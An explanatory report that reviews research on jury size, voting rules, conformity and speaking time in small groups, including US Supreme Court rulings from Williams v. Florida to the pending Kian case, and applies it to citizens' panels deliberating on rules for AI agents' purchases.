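In *Accuracy of Verdicts under Different Jury Sizes and Voting Rules*, Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2020) modelled jury size and decision rule together. In their model, there is a probability π that a juror perceives the evidence against a defendant as stronger than it is; otherwise, the juror perceives it as weaker. Jurors vote to convict if the perceived strength passes the threshold for reasonable doubt. Each votes once, without discussion. Under unanimity, adding jurors reduces wrong verdicts, but it also reduces correct ones because more juries hang. Relaxing the unanimity requirement increases both correct and wrong verdicts. Guerra and colleagues conclude that large non-unanimous juries and small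 unanimous ones are alternative ways to achieve accuracy.

Whether a larger jury does better can depend on the voting rule. If each juror independently votes for the right verdict 80% of the time, the chance of a correct unanimous verdict is 26% with six jurors and only 7% with twelve. Under a two-thirds rule, the chance of a correct verdict rises from 90% with six jurors to 93% with twelve, and the chance of a wrong one falls from 1.7% to 0.06%.

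Guerra and colleagues also claim that relaxing unanimity raises accuracy faster than shrinking the jury. This part of their argument is less secure, as it requires π to be exactly one half, meaning that jurors overestimate the evidence as often as they underestimate it. The published formula also counts only juries in which exactly the required number of people agree, so under a two-thirds rule it excludes a 10 to 2 vote, which should count. A draft by Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2019) counted juries in which at least the required number agree.

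Some experimental evidence supports looser voting rules in small groups. In *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule*, people looked at a noisy display and voted on whether it contained a signal. Groups of five or seven performed better under a simple majority than under stricter rules.

In *Juries in flux*, Parisi and Singh (2025) examined only unanimous juries and found that larger ones reach a verdict less often and are less often correct overall. They assumed that each juror is more likely than not to judge the defendant correctly and that jurors vote independently. If jurors are right 60% of the time, six of them agree on the right verdict in 4.7% of trials and on the wrong one in 0.4%. With twelve jurors, the figures are 0.2% and 0.002%. Correct verdicts fall by more percentage points than wrong ones because they were more common with six jurors.

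This measure counts a hung jury as a failure. In the same example, the share of reached verdicts that are correct rises from 92% to 99% as the jury grows. A larger jury that must be unanimous therefore suits someone who mainly wants to avoid a mistaken verdict, even though it is less likely to produce the decision that others want.

Both models leave out discussion, a serious omission for bodies that exist to discuss. If jurors voted independently on a single ballot, hung-jury rates would differ greatly between juries of six and twelve, but most studies of court records that Guerra and colleagues review found no detectable difference. Parisi and Singh acknowledge that a dissenter may give way more readily to a larger majority, which would make large juries more decisive.

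Unanimity can also protect innocent defendants less well than it appears to if jurors vote strategically. Under unanimity, a juror's vote to convict matters only if everyone else also votes to convict. A juror with doubts might reason that so many others are unlikely to be wrong, and vote to convict. Guerra and colleagues cite Feddersen and Pesendorfer, who found that large juries of strategic voters convict more innocent people under unanimity than under a supermajority.

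### Questions without a correct answer

Every result above assumes that one option is correct before anyone votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the controversial premise of jury theorems. The fact that makes an option correct could be a moral fact or a standard the society has already settled on, but it cannot depend on who is in the group or how they deliberate. Some judgments, such as those of taste, may have no such fact. The encyclopedia argues that the problem in politics is often an ambiguous question. For example, a voter in a presidential election could be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences.

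A panel on AI purchases could be looking for a true answer, the view the whole public would reach if it deliberated, or a fair compromise. The models apply better to some of these goals than to others.

Condorcet's theorem and the models that favour small groups both apply to factual questions, such as whether users read an agent's requests for approval. But a developer can usually measure the answer to such a question instead of asking a panel to vote on it.

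Condorcet's arithmetic carries over well when the aim is to find the view the public would hold after deliberating. Suppose 60% of the public would then favour a spending limit. A randomly chosen member who deliberates in the same way has a 60% chance of favouring it, so the majority in a group of 11 matches the public's majority 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 does so 98% of the time. With only two options, the probability p that a member sides with the public's majority cannot be below one half, because it equals that majority's share of the public. Small groups therefore lose their advantage on hard questions, because it came from sometimes departing from a mistaken majority, and any departure is an error when the aim is to find the majority's view.

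These figures are valid only if panel members are randomly selected, and volunteers are not. They also require that the public would reach a single view after deliberating. Different speakers or six more hours might lead the same public to a different conclusion, in which case the view being estimated would depend on the process used to estimate it. If separate panels with different speakers and schedules disagreed by more than chance would explain, enlarging a panel would only give a more precise estimate of the effect of that panel's process.

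A large panel with a simple majority may hinder a fair compromise. If the public splits 60–40 in favour of an agent asking before every purchase, a larger panel is more likely to side with the 60% and overrule the rest. Most people on both sides might accept a spending limit that each user sets, but none of these models predicts whether a panel will think of it. Under a simple majority, the 60% don't need to accept it, but under a two-thirds rule in a panel of 100 they need seven more votes, which gives them a reason to negotiate.

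### What a two-thirds rule means in panels of different sizes

A supermajority rule can therefore encourage compromise, but organisers may also adopt one as a safeguard against recommending something the public doesn't support. How well the safeguard works depends on the panel's size. The table shows the chance that at least two-thirds of a random panel will vote for a proposal, given the share of the public that would support it after deliberation. It assumes that members vote independently and that nobody changes the proposal to win votes.

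| Public support | 12 members (8 votes) | 100 members (67 votes) | 500 members (334 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 60% | 44% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 72% | 78% | 95% |
| 80% | 93% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A two-thirds voting rule is a nearly exact test of whether public support exceeds two-thirds in a panel of 500, but a much looser one in a panel of 12. In the smaller panel, a proposal with 60% public support passes nearly half the time, and one with 70% support fails more than a quarter of the time.

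A developer might want no more than a 5% chance of adopting a proposal that only half of the public supports. It would then need to require at least 10 votes out of 12 (83%), 59 out of 100 (59%) or 269 out of 500 (54%). If members seated at tables of ten influence each other's votes, with the correlation of 0.1 used for the margins of error, the threshold for a panel of 100 rises to about 62 votes.

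Unanimity becomes impractical as panels grow. Even if 99% of the public would support a proposal, the chance that every member of a random panel would support it is 89% with 12 members, 37% with 100 and under 1% with 500. A large panel could reach unanimity only if discussion persuaded the last dissenters or they gave up.

The jury models also leave out what happens after a failed vote. A court can retry a defendant after a hung jury, but when a panel misses its threshold, the developer's existing rule usually stays in place. A high threshold for changing a behaviour specification therefore favours the rule the company already wrote. Organisers could avoid this by putting the existing rule to the same vote as its alternatives and giving the developer the full count, even when no option reaches the threshold.

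## Six jurors or twelve: the US rulings and the jury studies

Formal models have to assume how jurors influence one another, but researchers can also compare juries that actually deliberated. Almost all of them have compared juries of six with juries of twelve, because of a 1970 US Supreme Court ruling. Twelve had been the usual number in England and the United States for centuries, but the ruling let states use six jurors to try serious crimes.

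### The ruling that allowed six

Florida has used six jurors for all but capital cases since 1877. In *Williams v. Florida* (1970), a defendant argued that this violated the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which guarantees an impartial jury but doesn't specify its size. The Court called the traditional twelve a "historical accident". *In Honor of Walter O. Weyrauch* (Smith and Saks, 2008) disputes that description at length. The Court then decided that six people could do a jury's work as well as twelve, a standard known as functional equivalence. Justice Thurgood Marshall was the only dissenter, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court will decide whether criminal cases must have 12 jurors*.

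The opinion named five functions of a jury: to represent a cross-section of the community, deliberate effectively, keep its majority from overwhelming its minority, establish the facts reliably and reach sound verdicts. Calabresi and colleagues, twelve professors who want the Court to overrule *Williams*, reviewed the evidence the opinion offered on each. They are not neutral, since they include Michael Saks, Shari Diamond and Valerie Hans, who produced some of the main research on jury size. But their criticisms mostly concern what the footnotes in *Williams* cite, which readers can check.

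The Court relied on its intuition that the difference between six and twelve jurors in representing a cross-section of the community was probably negligible. It gave no evidence on deliberation or fact-finding. It assumed that one juror facing five others could resist pressure from the majority as well as two facing ten, because the proportions are the same. But the studies it cited had found that having an ally matters far more than the size of the majority.

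The Court's evidence on verdicts was a footnote citing six "experiments", but none of the six sources reported an experiment. In the first, a judge recalled noticing nothing unusual about five-person juries in trials over the value of land taken for public use. The second repeated another writer's opinion that six jurors might deliberate just as well. The third described 43 civil cases in a Massachusetts court, where a clerk and three lawyers thought the smaller juries behaved no differently, and the fourth summarised the third. The fifth announced that a New Jersey county was planning a trial of six-person juries. The last discussed how much money smaller juries might save.

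The weakness of this evidence means that in 1970 nobody had properly tested whether six-person and twelve-person juries were equivalent, not that the Court was wrong about juries. The decision gave researchers a reason to test this.

### The ruling against five

The Court returned to jury size in *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), which concerned five-person juries. All the justices agreed that five was too few, but not on why. Justice Harry Blackmun's opinion reviewed the research that had followed *Williams*. *Brief for Petitioner*, by Eisinger, Petillo and colleagues, takes four conclusions from it: smaller juries deliberate less effectively, may be less accurate and consistent, represent minorities less well, and hang less often, which puts defendants at a disadvantage.

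Most of the studies Blackmun cited compared six jurors with twelve, so they were evidence against the six-person jury, which the ruling left in place. They had little to do with the difference between six and five, and Blackmun admitted that he could see no clear line between the two. According to Calabresi and colleagues, a law clerk had brought him the studies and suggested that *Williams* was wrongly decided.

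Representation also gives no special reason to stop at six jurors. If 10% of the public holds a view, cutting a random jury from twelve to six makes it 25 percentage points less likely to include someone who does, and removing one more juror makes it only another six points less likely.

Only one other justice joined all of Blackmun's opinion. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for three members of the Court, objected to its use of statistics and said that "a line has to be drawn somewhere". Six therefore became the legal minimum, although no study had identified it as the point below which juries stop working properly.

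Most states never took up the option of smaller juries. Six states still allow fewer than twelve jurors in at least some serious criminal cases, and not all of these states use six-person juries. When Smith and Saks surveyed state law in 2008, Utah allowed eight-person juries for felonies, and Arizona used eight jurors unless the possible sentence exceeded thirty years. Research that compares only six jurors with twelve cannot show whether eight has most of the advantages of either size.

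### Real juries and mock juries

Studies of court records cover jurors whose decisions have consequences, but the six-person and twelve-person juries in them usually heard different cases. This was a serious problem in early comparisons of civil juries, because lawyers could choose the jury size. A lawyer with a long, complicated claim for a large sum has more reason to ask for twelve jurors than one with a minor claim. Twelve-person juries would then deliberate for longer and award more money even if their size had no effect. This selection could also hide a real effect, because twelve jurors who understood evidence better but heard harder cases might do no better overall than six.

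Researchers using mock juries can show everyone the same trial and randomly assign people to groups of six or twelve. They can also record the discussion and test what each person remembers, which courts rarely allow with real jurors. But participants know that nobody will go to prison or pay damages, and they may give up an argument sooner than they would in court.

Saks and Mollie Marti (1997) made the main attempt to combine the two kinds of evidence, in a meta-analysis, a statistical synthesis of earlier studies. It covered 17 studies with 2,061 juries and about 15,000 jurors, an average of about seven per jury, so most of the juries must have had six members. Saks and Marti found that larger juries were more likely to include members of minority groups, deliberated for longer, hung more often and possibly recalled testimony more accurately.

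Pooling studies reduces random error but does not correct for how cases reached juries of different sizes. If lawyers sent harder cases to twelve jurors in several of the original studies, the pooled estimate of how jury size affects deliberation time will also include the effect of case difficulty. This problem affects the evidence on minority members less, because that evidence concerns who was on the jury, not what the case was like.

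### Who is on the jury

The clearest figures on real juries come from Diamond and colleagues (2009), who studied the selection and composition of juries in 277 civil trials in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Black people made up 25.0% of the venire, the people called to court as potential jurors, and Hispanic people made up 8.1%. The table shows the share of juries with no Black members and the share with no Hispanic members, each compared with the share a purely random draw would produce.

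| Juries with no member from the group | Six jurors: observed | Six jurors: random draw | Twelve jurors: observed | Twelve jurors: random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black jurors | 28.1% | 17.8% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Hispanic jurors | 66.3% | 60.2% | 40.4% | 36.3% |

The observed gap for Black jurors was 26 percentage points, but random selection from the same venire would produce a gap of only about 15. Chance may explain some of the difference. The percentages are consistent with 89 six-person juries and 188 twelve-person ones, in which case 25 of the six-person juries would have had no Black member, compared with about 16 expected from random selection. The six-person cases may also have drawn on venires with fewer Black people. For Hispanic jurors, the observed gap was also 26 points, close to the 24 that random selection would produce.

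Diamond and colleagues found that jury size affected the racial make-up of juries in Cook County much more than lawyers' challenges did. Lawyers there could remove some potential jurors without giving a reason, and their choices were related to race. But these removals do not explain the difference between juries of six and twelve, because they left the racial make-up of the available jurors almost unchanged, perhaps because the two sides removed different people.

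A minority juror is also more likely to have an ally on a larger jury. If 10% of people hold a view, a juror who holds it has a 41% chance of finding at least one ally among five other jurors and a 69% chance among eleven. The *Williams* Court overlooked this when it compared splits of 5–1 and 10–2. At that same 10%, many six-person juries would have one dissenter and far fewer would have two.

There is some evidence that a jury's make-up affects its decisions. Eisinger and colleagues cite Anwar and colleagues (2012), who studied race in criminal trials and concluded that larger juries would make outcomes more equal for white and Black defendants. This finding is a stronger reason to care about composition than headcount alone is, though it concerns race in criminal verdicts.

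### Memory, deliberation time and speaking turns

In their summary of the research, Calabresi and colleagues say that twelve-person juries deliberate longer, raise more issues and disagree more vigorously than six-person juries. The larger juries recall the evidence more accurately during deliberation, and their members remember it better when tested individually afterwards.

Larger juries remember more partly because they have more people. If each juror has a 20% chance of remembering a particular detail, at least one person remembers it in 74% of six-person juries and 93% of twelve-person ones. That person still has to mention it, and the others have to believe them. The advantage is much smaller for details that most people remember, since even a jury of six will almost always include someone who does.

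Better individual memory in larger juries is more surprising, since each juror sees and hears the same trial whatever the jury's size. The most likely explanation is that members of a larger jury hear more of the evidence repeated during deliberation. If so, a group that voted as soon as the trial ended would not get this benefit.

Irwin Horowitz and Kenneth Bordens (2002) ran an experiment on a complex civil trial, varying jury size, the complexity of the evidence and whether jurors could take notes. Calabresi and colleagues cite this experiment, the meta-analysis and a 2004 review for the National Center for State Courts as evidence that larger juries process evidence more effectively and consider more viewpoints. Eisinger and colleagues add that twelve-person juries are less likely to rely on irrelevant factors.

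This research mostly supports twelve jurors, but the finding on memory is less settled than the two briefs suggest. In 1997, Saks and Marti called better recall only a possible effect. Remembering more also does not necessarily mean deciding better. A jury might recall an extra witness and still reach the same verdict, and real trials usually leave no independent record of what happened that could be used to check the decision.

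Longer deliberation is ambiguous too. A larger jury may take longer because it examines the evidence more carefully, or because more people want to speak. If six people deliberate for an hour, they have an average of ten minutes each to speak. Twelve people deliberating for an hour and a half have only seven and a half minutes each, and would need two hours to have the same time as the smaller group.

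The main advantage researchers have found in smaller juries is that their members share speaking time more evenly. Calabresi and colleagues concede this, even though they want twelve-person juries. Even participation matters because a jury can include someone with a minority view without hearing much from them. Doubling the number of jurors makes it more likely that someone has noticed a problem, but it also makes it easier for that person to stay silent.

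In *Brief in Opposition*, Florida's lawyers Uthmeier, Terenzio and Mollica (2026) put more weight on this point in asking the Court not to reconsider *Williams*. They argue that a few outgoing people are more likely to dominate a jury of twelve. They also cite Kaushik Mukhopadhaya's (2003) economic argument that jurors in large groups may "free ride", paying less attention because they expect the others to do the work. The finding that members of larger juries remember more is evidence against this, at least for attention to testimony. It doesn't rule out free riding in the discussion, since a juror can remember the testimony without speaking up.

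### Hung juries

Intuitively, twelve people should find it harder to agree than six. If one person in a hundred would hold out against any majority, a random jury of six would include at least one such person 6% of the time, and a jury of twelve 11% of the time. Courts that switched to six jurors and kept the unanimity rule should therefore have seen fewer mistrials.

They mostly didn't, as Luppi and Parisi point out in *Jury Size and the Hung-Jury Paradox* (2013). Their first explanation is an informational cascade, in which people treat earlier speakers' opinions as evidence and start to discount their own. If the first four jurors say "guilty", the fifth may suspect that they noticed something and go along with them, and the sixth then hears five jurors agree. Twelve jurors who influence one another this way have fewer than twelve independent chances to disagree. Luppi and Parisi's second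 explanation is about differences among the jurors.

Saks and Marti's finding that larger juries hang more often may be compatible with this result, despite the apparent contradiction. Hung juries are uncommon, so a single set of court records can easily fail to show a moderate difference. Researchers would need about 400 juries of each size to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 6% and 11%. Saks and Marti's meta-analysis could detect smaller effects because it combined studies. It also included mock juries, where researchers set the time available for deliberation and may count a group that runs out of time as hung.

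Equal rates of hung juries are weak evidence that six and twelve jurors reach the same verdicts. Uthmeier and colleagues use the court data to answer the claim that extra jurors protect innocent defendants. They argue that if additional jurors often blocked convictions, twelve-person juries would hang more often. But a juror with doubts might instead persuade the others to acquit, which would protect the defendant without producing a hung jury.

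### Average verdicts and unusual ones

The *Williams* Court said juries of six and twelve showed "no discernible difference" in their results. Even if their average results are identical, smaller juries can make more extreme decisions, because each juror has more influence on the outcome. Calabresi and colleagues consider this the most important difference in verdicts.

For example, suppose the people in a community would award different damages in the same case, with an average of $100,000 and a standard deviation of $60,000. If each jury awards the average of its members' preferred sums, the average award is $100,000 for both jury sizes, but the standard deviation is about $17,000 for twelve-person juries and $24,000 for six-person juries. About 68% of the larger juries come within $17,000 of the average, compared with 52% of the smaller ones. Awards that differ from the average by more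 than $35,000 are over three times as common with six jurors.

Hans and Vidmar (1986) give almost the same figures in *Judging the Jury*. They write that over two-thirds of twelve-person juries would come close to the community's average award, against half of six-person juries, and that the smaller juries would be four times as likely to give extremely high or low awards. The close match suggests that these numbers come from sampling theory, not from real juries' awards. Real awards could vary more or less than the theory predicts, since jurors bargain and persuade one another, and one forceful person can pull a whole jury towards an unusual figure.

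Verdicts of guilty or not guilty vary for the same reason. Suppose 70% of a community would favour one verdict after hearing the evidence. The chance that most members of a random jury initially favour the other verdict is 7% with six jurors and 4% with twelve. That difference of three percentage points may matter a great deal to a defendant, but researchers would need many trials to detect it.

Uthmeier and colleagues compare conviction rates. Between 2017 and 2019, Florida's felony juries convicted in about 73% of the 7,252 cases they heard. Over the same years, the rates in three states that use twelve jurors were 78% to 81% in Texas, 84% to 86% in California and 74% to 75% in New York. These figures count against the idea that six-person juries convict almost everyone they try.

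The four states' conviction rates show little about the effect of jury size, however. The states have different laws, prosecutors and plea bargaining habits, so their juries hear different mixes of cases. California's rate is about ten points higher than New York's although both use twelve jurors, which gives some idea of how much these other factors matter. Also, if smaller juries made equal numbers of additional wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, the conviction rate would not change.

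The conviction rates neither support nor refute the claim by Eisinger and colleagues that six-person juries are more likely to convict. There is better evidence that smaller juries are less predictable, although the size of the effect on real verdicts is still uncertain.

### The case now before the Court

The Supreme Court is about to consider jury size again. A six-person jury convicted Hamed Kian, a Florida chiropractor, on five counts of practising with a suspended licence, each carrying up to five years in prison. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Hamed Kian, Petitioner v. Florida* (2026) shows that the Court agreed on June 15, 2026 to hear the case and set argument for January 13, 2027.

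Kian's lawyers rely mainly on history. They argue that people in 1791, when the Sixth Amendment was adopted, understood a jury to mean twelve people, and that the Court has already rejected the reasoning of *Williams*. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), it used historical evidence to require unanimous verdicts in state trials for serious crimes. The research on jury size is their fallback, in case the Court decides that a jury's function still matters.

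In their August brief, Calabresi and colleagues leave the history to others and argue that *Williams* fails its own test because six-person juries represent the community less well, deliberate less thoroughly and give less predictable verdicts. They also point out that no justice in *Ballew* explicitly endorsed functional equivalence or proposed another reason to accept six jurors.

In April, before the Court took the case, Uthmeier and colleagues defended the history and the result of *Williams*. They described the later research as "at most, mixed" and warned that about 5,000 Florida convictions were on direct appeal. On representation, they argued that the Constitution requires a fair cross-section in the venire, not on each jury. That may be enough to defeat a constitutional claim, but it doesn't refute the finding that smaller juries include fewer minority members. They did not address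 the findings on memory.

The research on hung juries and average verdicts is mixed. The evidence clearly favours twelve jurors for representation, and it favours six for equal speaking time. Courts have to set a single minimum from these findings, so they must decide how much each function matters, which no experiment can settle.

Florida's lawyers also cited the formal model by Guerra and colleagues among studies showing that unanimous six-person juries are accurate. The model contains no observations of jurors, and it assumes that they vote without discussion. It identifies two ways for juries to be accurate, and *Ramos* ruled out one of them, large juries without unanimity. If one accepts the assumption about voting, the model now supports Florida more than it would have before 2020.

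Francesco Parisi, a co-author of that model, filed a separate brief on September 30, two days after Florida filed its main one. His published work does not treat either size as best for every purpose. Parisi and Singh judge juries partly by the "Blackstonian ratio", the number of guilty people a legal system would let go free rather than convict one innocent person. They conclude that states' choices about juries often conflict with the ratios those states claim to follow.

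States have also defended smaller juries as a way to save money, but Eisinger and colleagues cite the American Bar Association's finding that six-person juries are only minimally cheaper and save little court time. A judge, lawyers and witnesses have to attend whether there are six jurors or twelve. The finding does not carry over to citizens' assemblies, where members' pay, travel and meals can take up a much larger share of the budget.

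In *Kian*, the Court could rule for Kian based entirely on what "jury" meant in 1791, or for Florida based on respect for precedent. Neither ruling would show whether groups of twelve deliberate better or whether six is enough.

### From juries to tables of ten and panels of 100

None of the jury studies included a discussion among 100 people, or one where ten tables had to combine their conclusions, so the findings on memory and speaking time apply mainly to the number of people at each table.

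A table of ten is between the two jury sizes that researchers tested. If each person has a 20% chance of remembering a detail, as assumed earlier, at least one person would remember it at 89% of tables of ten, close to the 93% for juries of twelve. If everyone shared an hour of discussion equally, each person would have six minutes to speak, compared with ten minutes in a group of six. These calculations suggest that a table of ten would behave more like a jury of twelve than a jury of six, but no experiment described here confirms it.

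Assembly organisers can also get some of the benefits of each size by other means. Juries usually deliberate without a facilitator, but an assembly can have one at every table to invite quiet members to speak. If this works well, it reduces the main disadvantage of a larger group, and organisers can use larger tables. An assembly can also give people written summaries and let them question the experts again. This makes the group less dependent on what its members remember, so organisers lose less by choosing smaller tables if the written material is good.

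Organisers can also control representation at each table more easily than courts can on a jury. A group that makes up 25% of the public would be missing from about 6% of randomly chosen tables of ten, but organisers who have 25 such people on a panel of 100 can seat at least two at every table. Jury research therefore gives organisers less reason to enlarge tables for demographic diversity than it gives courts to enlarge juries.

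A jury also has to reach one verdict, usually unanimously. A table discussing when an AI agent should ask before making a purchase can report two positions, with reasons for each. That takes some pressure off a dissenter, so being outnumbered is probably less of a danger than in a jury room. But it may also give people less reason to work through a disagreement, and the need to do so could be part of why juries deliberate as thoroughly as they do.

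For the panel as a whole, the most useful idea from the jury research is that smaller groups produce unusual results more often, even when the average result is the same. If 60% of the public would favour a spending limit after deliberation, the share in favour has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across random groups of six and 14 across groups of twelve. Doubling a panel from 50 to 100 members reduces the standard deviation by the same proportion, but only from about seven points to five. Organisers therefore gain much less stability from each additional member of a large panel than courts gain from each additional juror.

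This variation also affects how a developer should read repeated panels. In about 95% of comparisons, support in two random panels of 50 drawn from the same public would differ by 19 points or less, even with equally good speakers and facilitators. If 65% of one panel and 50% of the other supported a spending limit, the developer would have no good reason to conclude that the two had deliberated differently.

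## Experiments on speaking time and dissent in small groups

In a 60-minute session, equal turns would give each person 12 minutes to speak at a table of five, 6 minutes at a table of ten and 2.5 minutes in a single group of 24. Anyone who speaks for longer takes time from someone else, and the facilitator's remarks also use part of the hour.

In practice people don't take equal turns. Fay, Garrod and Carletta (2000), in *Group Discussion as Interactive Dialogue or as Serial Monologue*, found that the number of words each person speaks falls roughly exponentially from the most talkative to the quietest, in groups of both five and ten. The table divides an hour using an illustrative ratio, with each person speaking four-fifths as much as the person ranked just above them.

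| Minutes of speech in an hour | Table of five | Table of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 12 | 6 |
| Most talkative person | 17.8 | 13.4 |
| Fifth most talkative person | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Quietest person | 7.3 | 1.8 |

When a group grows from five people to ten, the most talkative person loses a quarter of their speaking time and the quietest loses three-quarters. The top five speakers at the table of ten would use 75% of the hour. This fits earlier research that Fay and colleagues review, in which the top four or five speakers did most of the talking in groups of ten or more.

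### Groups of five and groups of ten

Fay and colleagues tested whether group size also changes who influences whom. They randomly assigned 150 undergraduates to ten groups of five and ten groups of ten. Each participant read about a journalism student who had plagiarised, then ranked 13 issues, such as the extent of the plagiarism and the student's reasons for cheating, by their importance to the case. The groups spent about 20 minutes discussing what the university should do. Afterwards each member ranked the issues again alone, this time according to what the group had said and agreed.

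In groups of five, members' second rankings agreed most with those of the people they had exchanged the most turns with, and the most talkative person had no special influence. In groups of ten, members' second rankings agreed most with those of the most talkative person, regardless of whom they had exchanged turns with. Both comparisons control for how much people had agreed before the discussion.

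The transcripts show more back-and-forth between two speakers in groups of five than in groups of ten. In groups of five, 42% of three-turn sequences went back to the first speaker, compared with 29% in groups of ten. Members of the smaller groups also interrupted more often (31% of turns against 25%) and took shorter turns, averaging 17 words against 22.

Fay and colleagues played the recordings to 100 people who had taken no part in the conversations, to check whether the students in the groups of five had simply stopped listening to exchanges that didn't involve them. These listeners followed the dominant speaker's priorities when they heard a group of ten but not when they heard a group of five. The difference therefore seems to come from how people speak. In a large group they address everyone, while in a small one they talk to the person they are answering, and others find the exchange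 harder to follow.

This is a good reason to prefer tables of five when organisers want to hear a range of opinions, and Fay and colleagues agree. However, the second ranking measured what students thought their group had considered important, so it does not show that they had changed their minds about plagiarism. The result is most relevant to reporting, because whoever summarises the discussion at a table of ten is likely to pass on the dominant speaker's priorities, even if other members privately disagree.

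Fay and colleagues tested no sizes between five and ten, so the change could happen at six people or at nine. Their groups also had no facilitator. A facilitator could limit the dominant speaker's time, but that may not restore the two-way exchanges, because people would still be addressing a large group.

### One dissenter among six, or two among twelve

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch ran the best-known experiments on dissent. He asked people in a group which of three lines was the same length as another line. All but one of them were working for Asch, and on some trials these helpers all gave the same wrong answer aloud. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that the 123 real participants answered wrongly on 36.8% of those trials.

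Asch reported in 1955 that participants made only about a quarter as many errors when one other person in the room answered correctly. The size of the majority mattered much less than having an ally. Calabresi and colleagues summarise the findings as showing that two people could resist a majority of any size much better than one person could resist a majority of three.

Asch's results suggest that two dissenters among twelve people are in a stronger position than one among six, because each has an ally and the five additional opponents add little pressure. The Supreme Court treated the two cases as equal because the dissenters are outnumbered by the same ratio. Asch's results also suggest that a smaller group doesn't help a lone dissenter, who may find it about as hard to face four people as nine.

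Franzen and Mader repeated the line-judging experiment with 210 participants. Each faced five people working for the researchers, so a participant who disagreed with them was a lone dissenter in a group of six. Participants gave the wrong answer 33% of the time, or 25% when they were paid for correct answers. When asked about political statements instead of lines, they conformed 38% of the time.

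Other researchers have found similar rates of conformity, including outside 1950s America. Bond and Smith's meta-analysis of 44 close replications, mostly with male American students, found an average error rate of 25%. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists Franzen and Mader's study as successful, along with one from Bosnia and Herzegovina in which participants followed the majority on 35.4% of trials.

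People at a discussion table give reasons for their views, unlike people in these experiments. Franzen and Mader describe a study by Mallinson and Hatemi of 58 people, in which 38% changed their opinion on a local political issue after discussing it for 30 to 45 minutes, compared with 8% after reading information that contradicted their view. Some of those who changed their minds may have given in to pressure, but others may have been persuaded by a good argument, as an assembly intends. The conformity rates from line experiments therefore don't reliably predict how many assembly members would give in to pressure.

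None of these researchers compared one dissenter among six with two among twelve in a real deliberation. The nearest evidence comes from Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966), which Calabresi and colleagues quote. For one or two jurors to hold out to the end, Kalven and Zeisel wrote, "it appears necessary that they had companionship at the beginning of deliberations", from allies who later gave way. This may be partly because unclear evidence makes several jurors more likely to dissent at the start and also gives the last holdout better arguments.

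In a 1969 experiment, the social psychologist Serge Moscovici and colleagues tested whether a minority can change the majority's answers. They showed blue slides to groups of four real participants and two people following secret instructions. When the pair called every slide green, the others said "green" in about 8% of their answers. When the pair was inconsistent, the figure was about 1%. A consistent pair had some influence, but much less than a unanimous majority has over one person. *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, 2012) cites Moscovici's later work for the conclusion that minorities in small groups rarely persuade majorities.

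### Four ways to lose a minority view

A minority view can fail to reach the developer because nobody on the panel holds it, nobody says it, the people who hold it give it up, or the final report leaves it out. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another, and can even make it worse.

| Problem | Larger panel | Smaller table | Private ballot | Minority report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
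| Nobody holds the view | Helps | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Nobody says it | Little effect | Helps | Reveals the view but not the reasons | Little effect |
| Its holders give it up | Little effect | Fewer possible allies | Helps in part | May help |
| The report leaves it out | No effect | No effect | Adds a count | Adds the reasons |

Smaller tables give a quiet person more time and more influence over the people they talk to, but they also leave fewer seats for an ally. In the earlier example, where five people on a randomly seated panel of 100 hold a rare view, moving from tables of ten to tables of five cuts each one's chance of having an ally at the table from 32% to 15%. Organisers who use small tables therefore have more reason to seat people with a rare view in pairs.

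A private ballot before the discussion can reveal an opinion that nobody goes on to mention. A second one afterwards lets people keep an opinion without defending it in public. Comparing the two shows how many people changed their minds, but not whether they did so because of argument or pressure, unless the organisers also ask for reasons.

Privacy doesn't remove social influence either. In an early experiment by Richard Crutchfield, which Franzen and Mader review, people said whether a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened. Of those who answered alone, 19% agreed, compared with 58% of those who faced a group that agreed, even though the answers were anonymous. The samples were small (40 and 50 people), but the gap is large. The best time for a first ballot is therefore before members know what the others think.

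Common Ground for Action, an online discussion platform, has some of these safeguards. Kennedy, Sokhey and colleagues (2019), in *Demographics and (Equal?) Voice*, explain that participants record their preferences before discussing each option and that the software reveals everyone's answers at once, as totals. So nobody has to answer after hearing five other people's answers, as Asch's participants did.

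The same platform shows how a final report can omit participants' views. An action enters the "common ground" only if at least 75% of participants support it and say they can accept its drawbacks. In a session of 12 people, an action with eight supporters would not qualify. A developer who received only the common ground would not know that two-thirds of the group had supported the action, or what the other third thought.

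A minority report would fill that gap, but only if someone still holds the view at the end and has worked out the reasons for it. People may also be less willing to give in if they know from the start that the panel will publish one, since they can have their position recorded without winning over the majority. None of the experiments above tested this.

### Gender, decision rule and speaking time

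Some people speak less than their share even in small groups. Karpowitz and colleagues measured this in 94 groups of five. They randomly varied the number of women in each group, from none to five, and whether the group decided by majority or unanimity. Before doing a task for money, each group had to choose the fairest way to redistribute its members' earnings. Discussions lasted 25 minutes on average, and members then voted by secret ballot.

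The table shows the average share of the discussion for each woman and each man in the mixed groups. An equal share would be 20% per person.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
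| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

In an hour's discussion among five people, a lone woman would speak for 7.8 minutes under majority rule and 10.7 minutes under unanimity, compared with 12 minutes if everyone spoke equally. Karpowitz and colleagues think unanimity helps because a group that needs every vote expects to hear from everyone. But unanimity also encouraged lone men, who would speak for more than 17 minutes. Women therefore did best under unanimity when they were few and under majority rule when they were a large majority.

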